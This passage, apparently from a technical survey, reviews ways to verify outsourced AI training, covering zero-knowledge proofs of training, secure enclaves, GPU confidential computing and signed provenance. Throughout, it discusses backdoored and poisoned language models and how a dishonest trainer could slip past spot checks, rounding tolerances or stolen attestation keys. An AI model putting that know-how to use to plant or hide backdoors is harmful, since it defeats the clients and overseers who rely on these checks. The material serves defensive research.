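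Liu and Sharma protect the prover with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its secrets are hard to extract even for someone who can watch it run. They assume that the trainer can't imitate the scrambled program, copy its code for use elsewhere, or modify it without invalidating the record. They call this an engineering assumption, and it has no mathematical proof.

The prover and the trainer's code also have to share one running copy of Python, the language most researchers use to write training code, so the trainer's code might alter functions that the prover relies on. The prover repeatedly checks those functions for changes and rejects several kinds of suspicious code. Liu and Sharma describe this protection as "best-effort".

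Liu and Sharma tested the scrambled program by asking Kimi K3, an AI model working as a coding agent with access to the program, to produce a valid but false record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence that the program would withstand a saboteur, who could spend months and use better tools. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that they did not carry out a full professional security audit, and they don't claim that the protection is exhaustive.

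A client that accepts the assumption must also trust whoever builds the prover, because the verifier accepts only records from known versions of the prover. Secure enclaves, which a later section covers, would replace the scrambled program with protected hardware.

The other alternative is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The trainer could then control the whole computer without being able to fake the result. Liu and Sharma assume this kind of attestation in their security proofs, but in practice they use the scrambled program because it is faster, so the 1.19 figure applies to a version that depends on the engineering assumption. Liu and Sharma say zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs are usually too slow to be practical. One system they cite takes just under a second to prove a single update to a model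 with 10 million weights, about 1/200 the size of the model in their reference run.

Zero-knowledge methods could also help when the trainer won't reveal its data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then request the result of any calculation on the hidden data and a proof that it is correct. The auditor could use this to check whether a particular document was in the dataset, but to find poisoned data, they would still have to know which calculation to request.

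## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Training Witnesses depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and the trainer may find a way to break it. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the client doesn't have to trust anything on that machine, and the trainer can keep its data private. But proving one fine-tuning step on a large language model takes roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself, or more, and no published system has proved the training of such a model from scratch. In *SoK*, a 2026 review of ways to check training shared among several organisations, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues conclude that verifiable training is still resource-intensive and rarely scales to modern models.

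### What the proof establishes

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines a proof of training as a way for a trainer to show that it trained a model with some public algorithm. The full version of the claim also covers the data. As Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe it, the committed weights must come from running the declared algorithm on the committed dataset. In symbols, the trainer proves that it knows a dataset $D$, random numbers $r$ and weights $\theta$ for which

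$$C_D = \text{Commit}(D), \qquad C_\theta = \text{Commit}(\theta), \qquad \theta = \text{Train}(D, r)$$

The client sees only the commitments $C_D$ and $C_\theta$ and the procedure, Train. When the weights arrive, it checks them against $C_\theta$. If the client supplied the data, it can check $C_D$ too.

The training procedure usually can't stay secret, because the client needs it to check the proof. The *Framework* notes that this procedure is often a trade secret, so some trainers may refuse to provide this kind of proof.

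### Turning a training step into equations

The trainer first converts every number in the calculation to a whole number by multiplying it by a fixed scale and rounding. All further arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime $p$. With a scale of 100 and $p$ = 10,007, for example, 0.25 becomes 25 and −0.25 becomes 9,982, because 25 + 9,982 = 10,007, which leaves a remainder of 0. VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT use primes with about 77 digits.

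Most of a training step consists of matrix multiplications. If a layer has input $X$ and weights $W$, its output is $Y = XW$. Let $G$ be the gradient for that output. The gradients for the weights and the input are then

$$X^{\mathsf T}G \qquad\text{and}\qquad GW^{\mathsf T}$$

These are matrix multiplications as well, so one technique can prove both the model's predictions and the changes to its weights.

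Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, and a method called sumcheck lets the client check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the trainer claims that

$$1\times5 + 2\times6 + 3\times7 + 4\times8 = 70$$

The two lists of numbers can be written as formulas, $A = 1+x+2y$ and $B = 5+x+2y$. Setting $x$ and $y$ to 0 or 1 gives the four entries in each list. The check then has three stages:

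1. The trainer adds up $A \times B$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$, leaves $x$ open, and sends the result, $26+16x+2x^2$. At $x=0$ and $x=1$ this equals 26 and 44, which add up to 70 as claimed.
2. The client picks a random value for $x$, say 3, where the formula equals 92. The trainer sends a formula for the remaining variable, $32+24y+4y^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 32 and 60, which add up to 92.
3. The client picks a random value for $y$, say 5, where the formula equals 252. It works out $A$ and $B$ at that point and gets 14 × 18 = 252, so it accepts.

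A trainer who claimed 71 would have to send a false formula in the first stage, such as $26+17x+2x^2$. At $x=3$ this equals 95 instead of 92, so the trainer has to defend another false number, which the client will detect in the last stage. The trainer escapes only if the client happens to pick a value of $x$ where the true and false formulas agree, and two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two of the $p$ possible values.

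Each stage halves the problem, so a sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds. In general, a false sum passes with a probability of at most

$$\frac{\mu n}{p}$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds and $\mu$ is the highest power in the formulas. For the longest such check in zkLLMPoT, with $n$ = 23 and $\mu$ = 4, this is less than one in $2^{248}$.

The last stage requires the values of $A$ and $B$ at a random point, which the client can't calculate if $A$ and $B$ stand for private weights. The trainer therefore supplies these values with a short proof that they match its commitments. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the value at a random point.

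Other operations, such as exponentials, aren't sums of products. For these, the trainer and client agree on a table of correct inputs and outputs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose the table contains the entries 3, 4 and 5, and the trainer used 3 twice and 5 once. For a random number $\beta$, the client checks that

$$\frac{1}{\beta+3}+\frac{1}{\beta+3}+\frac{1}{\beta+5} = \frac{2}{\beta+3}+\frac{0}{\beta+4}+\frac{1}{\beta+5}$$

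The left side comes from the entries used and the right side from the table, with a count for each entry. If the trainer had used a 7, the left side would include $1/(\beta+7)$, and the two sides would be equal only for a few unlucky values of $\beta$.

Finally, the trainer links these proofs by showing that each layer's output is the next layer's input and that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The client doesn't have to take part in every round, because the trainer can derive the random challenges from a hash of everything it has sent so far. Anyone can then check the finished proof.

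### Why the client needs no tolerance or second provider

Proof-of-learning failed largely because the verifier had to accept small differences between honest runs. A proof system avoids this problem because it uses whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The trainer still has to round when it scales the product of two scaled numbers back down, but the equations include the rounding rule, so the trainer has to prove that it rounded correctly.

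The client doesn't need another provider to repeat the work, because its random challenges expose a false result. If the trainer proves every step, sabotaging one step in 100,000 is as hard to hide as sabotaging all of them. VeriML lacks this advantage because the trainer proves only a few sampled steps.

The guarantee relies on cryptographic assumptions. Liang and colleagues put the chance of their system accepting a false claim at about one in $2^{127}$, assuming nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem for the elliptic curve they use. A large quantum computer could solve it. Some other proof systems rely instead on hash functions, which probably resist quantum computers.

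A client also has to trust the software that checks the proof, because a program can leave out a necessary check even when the mathematics behind the proof system is sound. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested a version of zkLLM, which proves the outputs of models that have already been trained. Its proofs still passed after the researchers altered the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

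### From a thousand weights to 13 billion

In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training, for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. According to Liang and colleagues, the commitment for a model with about 1,000 weights took just over an hour, and generating the proof took another 10 minutes. The proof was 350 megabytes.

*zkDL* (2023) then applied zero-knowledge proofs of training to neural networks. It runs on GPUs and combines the proofs for different layers and steps, so the trainer doesn't have to prove them one after another.

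In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, which proves complete training steps for deep networks. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, Liang and colleagues report that each step took 882 seconds to prove, while checking the proof took 0.13 seconds. A run of 10,000 steps would therefore need

$$10{,}000 \times 882 \text{ s} = 8{,}820{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 102 \text{ days}$$

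of proving. The image classifiers in the proof-of-learning experiments trained for 78,000 steps, which would take more than two years at this rate.

Liao, Wang and colleagues extended proofs to much larger models by covering only LoRA fine-tuning, in which the original weights stay fixed. They first described the method in *zkLoRA* (2025), later published as *VeriLoRA* (2026). They tested it on six language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving one training step took 122 to 249 seconds, and creating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The tests used one training example per step, whereas real training usually uses several.

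VeriLoRA's proof covers the model's predictions, the gradients and the update to the LoRA matrices. It hides the base model, the data and the LoRA matrices from the verifier. A provider with a secret base model could therefore use VeriLoRA but not ReplayAudit.

Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, later measured VeriLoRA again. With 2,048 tokens of text, proving one training step took 253 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights and 327 seconds for one with 13 billion. They estimate that proving the smaller model's step took about 11,000 times as long as the ordinary step, although they also cite the VeriLoRA paper's estimate of about 1,000 times. Checking the proof for the larger model took 47 seconds, while Liao and colleagues had reported less than 4 seconds for every model. The client would have to repeat this check for every step unless the trainer combined the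 proofs.

Proving time grew more slowly than text length. For the smaller model, increasing the text 32-fold, from 64 to 2,048 tokens, made proving about 6.7 times slower. Part of the work, opening the commitments to the fixed base weights, took about 11.5 seconds at every length. Memory was a stricter limit, since the 13-billion-weight model needed 56 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens, too much for a 40-gigabyte GPU.

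### What Verifiable Fine-Tuning supports

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to produce one proof that a released model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a committed dataset. It folds the proofs for individual steps into a single certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a client can check in under 0.2 seconds. The commitments also cover where the data came from, its licences, and quotas for how much of each kind the trainer may use.

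They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per LoRA step with 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, which makes this figure hard to interpret. If the model had 7 billion weights, the system would be 8 to 15 times as fast as VeriLoRA, though it used two to four GPUs instead of one. If the model was much smaller, there may be no improvement.

| System | Model | Proving time per step | Time for 1,000 steps |
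|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 s | 10.2 days |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, 7 billion weights | 253 s | 2.9 days |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, 13 billion weights | 327 s | 3.8 days |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 s | 4.7–8.7 hours |

The last column assumes the trainer proves the steps one after another on the hardware used in each test. The VeriLoRA times are from Xia and colleagues.

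Akgül and colleagues also report that no run exceeded its data quotas. This is expected in an honest test, but it is weak evidence about a trainer who attacks the system. They conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today for real projects. The design addresses the right questions, including how the trainer selects its batches, but a client would need to know the model's size before relying on that conclusion.

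### Proving a score instead of the training

The system that Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, zkLLMPoT, avoids the cost of proving each step by leaving the training out. It proves how well the finished model does on questions the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the model's error in predicting text, and the range of acceptable results.
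2. The trainer fixes the equations for the model and the measurement, then commits to the weights.
3. The auditor sends the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the result.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the result is in the agreed range.

The trainer commits to the model's weights before seeing the questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. The amount of computation is the same whether training took a hundred steps or a million. For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. Committing to the weights, which the trainer does once per model, took another 138 to 206 seconds for the four smaller models.

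These times cover only the main operations. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately, on matrices of the right size filled with artificial numbers, and added up the results. They estimated some times from measurements at other sizes. A complete proof for a real model may therefore take longer.

A passed check certifies the outcome of training but not the process, so the trainer could have used any data and any procedure, including one that planted a backdoor. Choosing the questions afterwards doesn't help much against a backdoor, because the auditor's texts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues' result for clients who can only query a model also applies here.

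A client who receives the weights can run the same test without a proof, so the system is more useful to a regulator or customer who never sees the weights. Liang and colleagues caution that a certificate is not a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

### A design for the largest training runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check the training of the largest language models. The main purpose is to let governments enforce agreements on AI, for example by confirming that a developer stayed below a limit on computing power. Nobody has built the system.

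It relies on three kinds of evidence, which the paper calls anchors:

- Before training, the developer commits to the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
- During training, a device that the auditor trusts records fingerprints of the data passing between the developer's machines.
- At every step, the developer's GPUs commit to six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model.

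The network device is necessary because the developer produces the other two kinds of evidence itself. Without an outside record, the developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

After the developer has committed to its record, the auditor randomly selects steps to check. The developer reruns them on its GPUs and gives the results to a program that produces a zero-knowledge proof. The program confirms that these results match the earlier commitments and recalculates only a random sample of them, using the same floating-point rounding as the GPUs.

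The proposed sample is 4,605 entries from each large matrix. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

A careful saboteur might change far fewer entries. One matrix in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' example has about 33.5 million entries, so if only one were wrong, a sample of this size would have a 0.014% chance of including it. The researchers leave open how small a harmful change could be.

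Sampling the steps causes the same difficulty: the proofs are cryptographic, but the assurance about the whole run is again that of a spot check. If 1% of the steps are bad, a random check of 1,000 steps misses them all only about 0.004% of the time. But if the developer corrupts one step in a run of 100,000, the same check has about a 1% chance of selecting it.

Limits on computing power are easier to enforce because a developer has to cheat on a large scale to break them. If a developer secretly trains on ten times as much data as it declared, two random checks of the training inputs will expose it with 99% probability. Detecting an addition of 0.01% with the same probability would require about 46,000 checks.

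### The estimate of 2% to 10%

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. They cite an earlier estimate by Mauricio Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000. The two estimates are for different levels of assurance. Most of the saving comes from checking samples instead of proving every calculation, which by their count reduces the work for a single step by a factor of roughly 100,000.

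Even with sampling, proving one full step of a model with 405 billion weights would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000. The example budget for a 100,000-step run therefore includes only ten such proofs, along with about 10,600 smaller checks, and totals $326,000.

The largest part of the estimate is the time added by making GPUs repeat their results exactly. Using eight GPUs and a model with 7 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this added 1.6% to training time for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192. They expect the commitments to add 0.5% to 1.5%, but this assumes better software than the version they tested, which added 1.6% to 3.3%.

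They think a working demonstration is possible within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips. The 36-month estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates the gradients, in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has done this even for a language model with a million weights, and if it is infeasible, they would have to redesign the method.

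Matching the recorded network traffic to the numbers in the model is also hard, because NVIDIA's communication software has no stable public format. The auditor's device can't see data passing between GPUs inside the same machine. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, models that send each token to only some of their parts, or training runs spread across several data centres.

Based on published fault rates, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect hardware faults to cause 100 to 1,000 undetected calculation errors in a run of this size. An honest developer could therefore fail a check, and a dishonest one could try to pass off sabotage as a hardware fault.

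### Whole numbers and real GPU arithmetic

Existing proofs of training use whole numbers, but GPUs normally train models with floating-point numbers. A proof about the whole-number calculation doesn't establish that the trainer ran the GPU calculation honestly, because the two calculations produce slightly different weights.

If the trainer delivers the weights from the whole-number calculation, the proof applies to exactly the model the client receives, but that model may be slightly worse. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, the approximations increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

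If the trainer instead delivers the weights from an ordinary GPU run, someone again has to set a tolerance for how far the two results may differ, and a saboteur could look for harmful changes that fit within it. The same question arises for zkLLMPoT, which proves the score of a whole-number copy of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid the mismatch by checking floating-point operations directly, but they have to sample them because the usual shortcuts for checking a whole matrix multiplication fail when the result depends on the order of addition.

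### Who chose the random numbers

A proof can be valid even if the trainer chose harmful random numbers, unless the proof also covers how the trainer drew them. In VeriLoRA, the random starting matrices are an input to the procedure, and the trainer selects each batch before the three stages that the proof covers. The proof therefore shows that the trainer calculated correctly from these matrices and batches, but not that it chose them fairly.

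Akgül and colleagues deal with part of this by requiring a public starting model and a batch-selection method that others can check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the developer commit to its seed in advance, but in a specification that the auditor never sees. They acknowledge that proving where the starting weights came from needs further work.

### Harmful data behind a valid proof

If the trainer commits to poisoned data and trains on it as declared, the proof will pass, as ReplayAudit's simulated audits did in the same situation. Zero knowledge can make the problem worse, because the privacy that attracts trainers to these proofs also prevents the client from looking for poison. An auditor who replays the training at least sees the examples, but the client receives only a commitment and a proof.

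The trainer could prove particular facts about the hidden data, such as the share that a public filter flags as unsuitable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include such claims in their design. But a filter catches only what its makers thought to look for, and the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would hardly change the share it flags.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) describes proofs that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base model only in a limited way, for example because the change is small, affects few weights or has low rank. These proofs could expose a trainer who rewrote much of the model while claiming a minor update. They would not exclude every backdoor, since a backdoor planted with LoRA is itself a low-rank change.

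## Secure enclaves and signed provenance

With a zero-knowledge proof, the client doesn't have to trust the trainer's machine, but the proof is very slow to produce. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where a program can run without interference from the machine's owner, slows training much less. The hardware signs a statement of what ran there. On one server with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, this protection added 11% to 13% to training time with 16-bit numbers. But the client has to trust the hardware, and in 2025 researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could extract the keys that some processors use for signing.

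### How a chip vouches for a program

Whoever controls a computer's operating system can normally read and change the memory of every program on it. A processor with enclave support blocks this access to an enclave's memory and encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the chip. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

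A remote client can't see whether the trainer used an enclave or what the trainer put inside it. The processor therefore measures the program by hashing the enclave's memory before the program starts. The program can later request a report that contains this measurement and a short piece of its own data, such as a hash of its results. The machine signs the report with a secret key that the machine's owner shouldn't be able to access.

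The client also needs evidence that the key belongs to a genuine chip. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain of signatures for TDX. An Intel enclave on the same machine signs the report with an attestation key. A second key, which Intel has certified, signs the attestation key. If every signature is valid and nobody has stolen the keys, the report came from a genuine Intel processor.

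### One run, from dataset to weights

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, used SGX to produce signed statements about how a model was trained and how well it performs. If the client supplies the dataset and settings, a run in their system would go as follows:

1. The client reads the training program and works out what measurement an enclave running it should report.
2. The trainer starts the program in an enclave, and the processor measures it together with the software libraries it uses.
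3. The program reads the dataset and hashes it in the same pass, so the trainer can't supply one file for the hash and another for the training.
4. The program trains the model inside the enclave.
5. It hashes the finished weights and requests a signed report.
6. The client checks the signatures and the measurement. It then compares the hashes in the report with its own dataset and with the weights it received.

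The signed statement has the form

$$\text{Sign}\bigl(\text{“training”},\,H(\theta),\,H(M),\,H(D),\,H(T)\bigr)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $M$ for the model design, $D$ for the dataset and $T$ for the settings. The report also shows whether the enclave ran in debug mode. The client should reject it if so, because debug mode lets outsiders look inside and interfere.

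If the hardware works as intended, signed provenance from a secure enclave is strong evidence of how a model was trained. Every training step runs inside the enclave, so the client doesn't need to spot-check steps or allow for rounding differences.

The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the trainer wrote it, somebody the client trusts has to read the code, including the libraries. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a training method that protects privacy. An attestation can confirm that the program used the method, but a bug in the program may still make the protection worthless. Training on a poisoned dataset also produces a valid report, just as it would pass a replay check or produce a valid zero-knowledge proof.

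The program's source of random numbers also matters, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can hide a backdoor there. Drawing the random numbers inside the enclave prevents this, but taking a seed from the trainer's settings file does not, unless the client chose the seed.

### A model card that a client can check

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that lists a model's training data, intended uses and test scores. Readers usually have to take these claims on trust. Laminator replaces them with signed statements from separate enclaves and links the statements by their hashes. For example:

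- One enclave states that the dataset with fingerprint A contains a certain proportion of women.
- A second states that the weights with fingerprint B came from training on dataset A.
- A third states that weights B scored 81% on the test set with fingerprint C.
- An outside organisation certifies that C is the standard test set for this task.

The links stop a trainer from training one model on the approved data and publishing the score of another. The verifier also needs a list of known enclaves and the claims each may sign. Otherwise, the trainer could write a program that signs arbitrary scores and run it in a genuine enclave.

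Producing the training statement added at most 0.32% to the running time, or 35 milliseconds out of 11 seconds for the smallest model. Duddu and colleagues measured this against training that already ran inside an enclave, on an ordinary processor without a GPU. Their larger model for classifying film reviews had only about 2 million weights, yet training it on 37,500 reviews took 59 hours, of which Laminator accounted for about an eighth of a second. The low percentage is therefore a poor guide to what a client would pay for enclave training as a whole.

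The backdoored loan classifier in Goldwasser and colleagues' example would still have earned a genuine certificate of high accuracy.

### Records that follow a model between companies

One company may collect the data for a model, another may train it and a third may fine-tune it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links signed records across these stages. At each stage, software in a TDX virtual machine hashes all inputs and outputs and signs a record of the hashes. Each record also contains the hash of the previous stage's record. All the records go into a log that allows additions but no changes, so a company can't quietly replace one later.

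The client starts with the delivered model and works backwards, checking that each input was the output of an approved earlier stage. This would expose a contractor who skipped a stage or replaced the dataset between stages. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the language model BERT, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues work at Intel, which sells the hardware. They assume that the log's operators are honest, and they exclude physical attacks.

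Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, released an open-source tool called AICert that produces a similar certificate for a single training run on a rented cloud machine. AICert relies on a trusted platform module, a component that records which software a computer has started. The cloud provider supplies this component in software, so the client has to trust the provider. Mithril warns that AICert doesn't inspect the data or code for backdoors.

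Model signing is simpler than using a secure enclave, but it proves less. The developer hashes the model's files and signs the hash with its own key. The Open Source Security Foundation has a project that standardises this. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key released the files and that nobody has changed them since. It could protect a client from an impostor on a public hub, if the client knows the real developer's key. It gives no information about the training, so a trainer who plants a backdoor can still produce a valid signature. The signature might still be useful in a later dispute, because the trainer would find it hard to deny having released those files.

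### Extending the protection to GPUs

Training a large model inside a CPU enclave is far too slow. Since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA has sold GPUs with a confidential computing mode that works with a protected virtual machine on the CPU. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data they exchange because the trainer could tap or alter the connection between them. In a server with several protected GPUs, the links between them need encryption too. Each GPU decrypts the data to work on it in memory inside the chip's package.

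The GPU has its own chain of signatures. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it creates an attestation key and signs it with the identity key. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which the GPU includes in its signed report so that nobody can reuse an old one. The verifier then compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. A client who relies on this arrangement trusts both NVIDIA and the maker of the processor.

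Protecting a whole virtual machine leaves a gap that SGX doesn't have. The measurement covers the software the machine started with, but an administrator may be able to log in afterwards. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, can enter a protected machine and act with full privileges. Their system, EnclaveX, measures the training program separately after the machine has started and gives it the keys to its data only if that measurement is correct. This mainly protects the data's secrecy, but administrator access also matters to a client who cares about the weights.

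### What GPU protection costs

Published figures for the slowdown caused by GPU protection range from almost none to more than 80-fold. Most of the difference comes from how often GPUs have to exchange data.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied the common arrangement in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs pass their gradients around a ring until each has the total. With $n$ GPUs and $k$ exchanges per training step, each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt

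$$4k(n-1)$$

times. An image classifier needed five exchanges per step, which makes 60 operations with four GPUs. GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, needed 142 exchanges, or 1,704 operations.

On four GPUs, training with protection took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times. With eight GPUs and the default settings, GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long. These results overstate the slowdown a client would see today. NVIDIA had not yet released the software for protecting several GPUs together, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own code. They also gave each GPU only one GPT-2 example at a time, so it did little computation relative to the overhead.

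In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how the real protection affects performance on eight B200s, the generation after Hopper, by running each job with protection on and off on the same server. Calculations inside the GPU were almost unaffected, and the whole training slowdown came from encrypted traffic between GPUs.

| Task | Hardware | Cost of protection |
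|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2-XL, default settings | 4 GPUs, imitated encryption | 41.6 times as slow |
| Training GPT-2-XL, larger exchanges | 4 GPUs, imitated encryption | 3.03 times as slow |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 13% more time |
| Training the same model, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 24% more time |
| Training a 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200s | 11% more time |
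| Running a 229-billion-weight model | 4 or 8 B200s | about 1.5% or 3% less output |
| Running an 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less output |
| Running an 8-billion-weight model | 1 H200 | 35–63% less output |

The last three rows are for running a finished model, which is usually what vendors are referring to when they claim negligible overhead. The H200 figure comes from Schambach and colleagues. Even then, the overhead depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid reduced it to less than 1% on a single B200 by changing how the software copies data between the processor and the GPU.

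The training figures are the relevant ones for a client comparing methods, and an overhead of 11% to 13% is far lower than that of Open-1B's bit-for-bit training. But the Blackwell figures come from one server. Training across several would probably add more overhead, because confidential mode blocks the fast route GPUs normally use to send data over a network. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test whether the protection works.

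### A small enclave that checks a large GPU

Many data centres still use GPUs with no protected mode, such as NVIDIA's A100, but the CPUs in the same servers often support enclaves. Two systems from 2026 train on the unprotected GPUs and use a CPU enclave only to check samples of the GPUs' work.

The first is AFTune, from *Trusting What You Cannot See*. The paper reports that training even a modest image model entirely inside a processor enclave took 31 times as long as on a GPU, and that large language models did not fit in the enclave. AFTune therefore divides the run into a grid of blocks, each covering a group of layers for a group of training steps, such as four layers for eight steps. The provider saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends the client fingerprints of those values.

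After training, the client picks blocks to check. An enclave on the provider's machine recomputes each one and compares the result with the saved values. The values at a block's edges determine everything inside it, so the enclave needs to hold only a few layers at a time. The client learns whether the block passed but never sees the weights, so the provider can keep its model secret.

Recording the run added 11% to 28% to training time for a model with 14 billion weights, and 18% to 36% for one with 8 billion. The enclave took between 21 seconds and about two minutes to check a block. Storage was a bigger burden, because the saved values took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for only 2,048 training examples.

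AFTune is more likely to detect cheating that affects more blocks. If the provider skips half the training steps, a client who checks 5% of the blocks detects it 99.3% of the time. If the provider alters a tenth of the 8-billion-weight model's parameters at a single step, the change can fit in one block, and a client who checks half the candidate blocks has a 50% chance of finding it.

Unapproved training examples are easier to find, because they have to enter through the first group of layers and the client can concentrate its checks there. The AFTune paper considers an earlier backdoor that used 1,401 poisoned examples. These would appear in at least 22 of the first group's blocks, so checking a tenth of those blocks would catch the provider about 90% of the time. By the same calculation, 250 poisoned examples packed closely together would appear in only four blocks, reducing the chance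 to about 34%.

The enclave and the GPU round differently, so AFTune also needs a tolerance. Its developers tried to hide backdoors within the tolerance by making small changes to the weights, but the changes didn't work until they were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. When AFTune was used to check a finished model's answers, however, 16-bit arithmetic left enough room for an attack, and the developers recommend at least 32-bit. The training result is encouraging, although attackers eventually exploited the tolerance in proof-of-learning.

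The second system, described in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), is stricter about the tolerance. It checks differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. At each step, the trainer caps the size of every example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a motive to leave it out and still claim that its model protects privacy.

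In this system, the enclave keeps the official copy of the weights and chooses the random numbers. Each training step has four stages:

1. The GPU calculates the gradient and commits to it.
2. The enclave rejects the gradient if it is larger than the cap allows.
3. The enclave makes a secret random choice, with a 10% chance of recalculating the gradient itself.
4. If the gradient passes, or the enclave doesn't check it, the enclave adds the noise and updates the weights.

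The trainer can't alter the weights between steps, because the enclave makes every update. The trainer can falsify only the gradient, and the cap limits how far a false gradient can move the model.

The enclave stops the run when the small differences between its gradients and the GPU's add up to more than a fixed limit. A trainer who tampers a little at every step, staying within the tolerance each time, will therefore probably exceed the limit.

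At this rate of checking, the enclave has a 99.5% chance of catching a trainer who submits 50 plainly false gradients, but only a 10% chance of catching one who submits a single false gradient. Ge and colleagues accept this weakness because they mainly expect trainers to cheat to raise a model's accuracy. In their tests, falsifying up to 50 steps improved most models by less than one percentage point. Those tests don't show how many steps a trainer would have to falsify to plant a backdoor.

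The checks made ordinary private training on language-model tasks take 4.4% to 14.9% longer, while training entirely inside the enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The models were small by current standards, and Ge and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA.

### When the suspected trainer owns the machine

All these systems assume that the enclave works. AFTune acknowledges that a compromised enclave would undermine its guarantees. This is a serious assumption for outsourced training, because the trainer may own the server and have unlimited time alone with it.

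In October 2025, separate research teams published three attacks on server enclaves, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the researchers placed an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on the type in current servers. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for TEE.fail. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. TEE.fail also showed that forged reports could undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's protected GPUs.

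Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Some researchers who build on these products have assumed stronger protection. Schambach and colleagues, for example, say their system should withstand an attacker who can physically probe the memory, but the system can't be more secure than the processor it runs on.

A stolen signing key would be worse for the client than a missed spot check. With the key, the trainer could run any training on an ordinary computer, then sign a report that the approved program had run on the approved data. Every check by the client would pass, even if repeated. The chip's maker could withdraw the key's certificate, but only after learning of the theft.

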